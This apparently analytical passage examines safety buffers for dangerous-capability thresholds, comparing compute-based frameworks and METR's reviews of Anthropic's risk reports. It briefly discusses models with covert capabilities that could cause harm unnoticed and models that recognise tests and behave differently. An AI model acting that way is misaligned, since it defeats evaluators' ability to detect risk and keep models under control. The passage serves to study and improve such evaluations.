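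How much compute the lower pass mark is equivalent to depends on the scaling curve. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model used 67 times as much compute as the smallest, and its odds of a right answer were about 30 times as high. If success on a dangerous task rose as steeply, the lower pass mark would be equivalent to about 15 times the compute. On the flatter logistic curve in the earlier example, where 100 times the compute raised the odds by a factor of only 2.25, it would be equivalent to more than 200,000 times the compute. An evaluator who doesn't know the curve can still apply this kind of margin, but can't tell how many enhancements it would cover.

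The companies' early frameworks also used effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. These figures set how often to test, not how large a buffer to leave, but the two are connected because a model can pass a threshold unnoticed between tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning. None of these frameworks gave a formula for combining the gains from several enhancements.

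The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to set a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin should allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. A combined gain could be used in either allowance, but the developer has to decide how to estimate it.

Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute raise a similar problem. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains one with 2 × 10^25. With a combined gain of 3, the model performs like an unenhanced model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With a combined gain of 9, it performs like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26, which is above it. The law wouldn't cover the model in either case. Davidson and colleagues warn that such laws would miss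 cheap enhancements.

Anthropic has since replaced its 2023 policy. Mowshowitz relays criticism that version 3 gives up the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't offer enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The dispute affects the value of a buffer, because even a wide one does little good if the policy requires no action when a model enters it.

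Protective measures also have to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 until April 2026 that a higher estimate of the models' capabilities would not have fixed.

Anthropic now uses a threshold based on results for the automation of AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company sets it at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The pace of work inside the company already reflects every tool and scaffold its staff use, so nobody needs to multiply the gains from each one. However, Anthropic can observe this pace only after its staff have put a model to work, and can't use it to estimate what outsiders might add to a stolen copy.

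### Low risk because of limited capability

The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

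METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gives limited capability as one reason for judging the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

A judgement that relies on limits to a model's capabilities holds only if no combination of enhancements the model will have could remove those limits. Overstating how much of the model's capability the tests brought out would therefore be incautious. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The company acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly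 with scale. A sudden change would also make gains measured on earlier models unreliable.

For a model that works inside the company, evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing it with the same tools, scaffolds and running time that staff give it. Multiplying separately measured gains would be a poor substitute. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to allow for, because neither method would necessarily reveal it. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its report.

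Testing the full system can also fail to show how far it is below a threshold. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these results and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

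METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. This evidence is a sensible basis for a judgement, but it doesn't show how far the model is from the dangerous level in units of compute, so an evaluator can't tell whether a further gain of 3 or 9 would matter.

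The problem persists with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic and METR have disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident in this assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review.

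METR's two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to lie below the level of danger. But if a model crosses the threshold before anyone agrees that it has, part of the buffer is already gone when protective measures start. A buffer sized only for future enhancements, even by multiplying all their gains, will then be too small.
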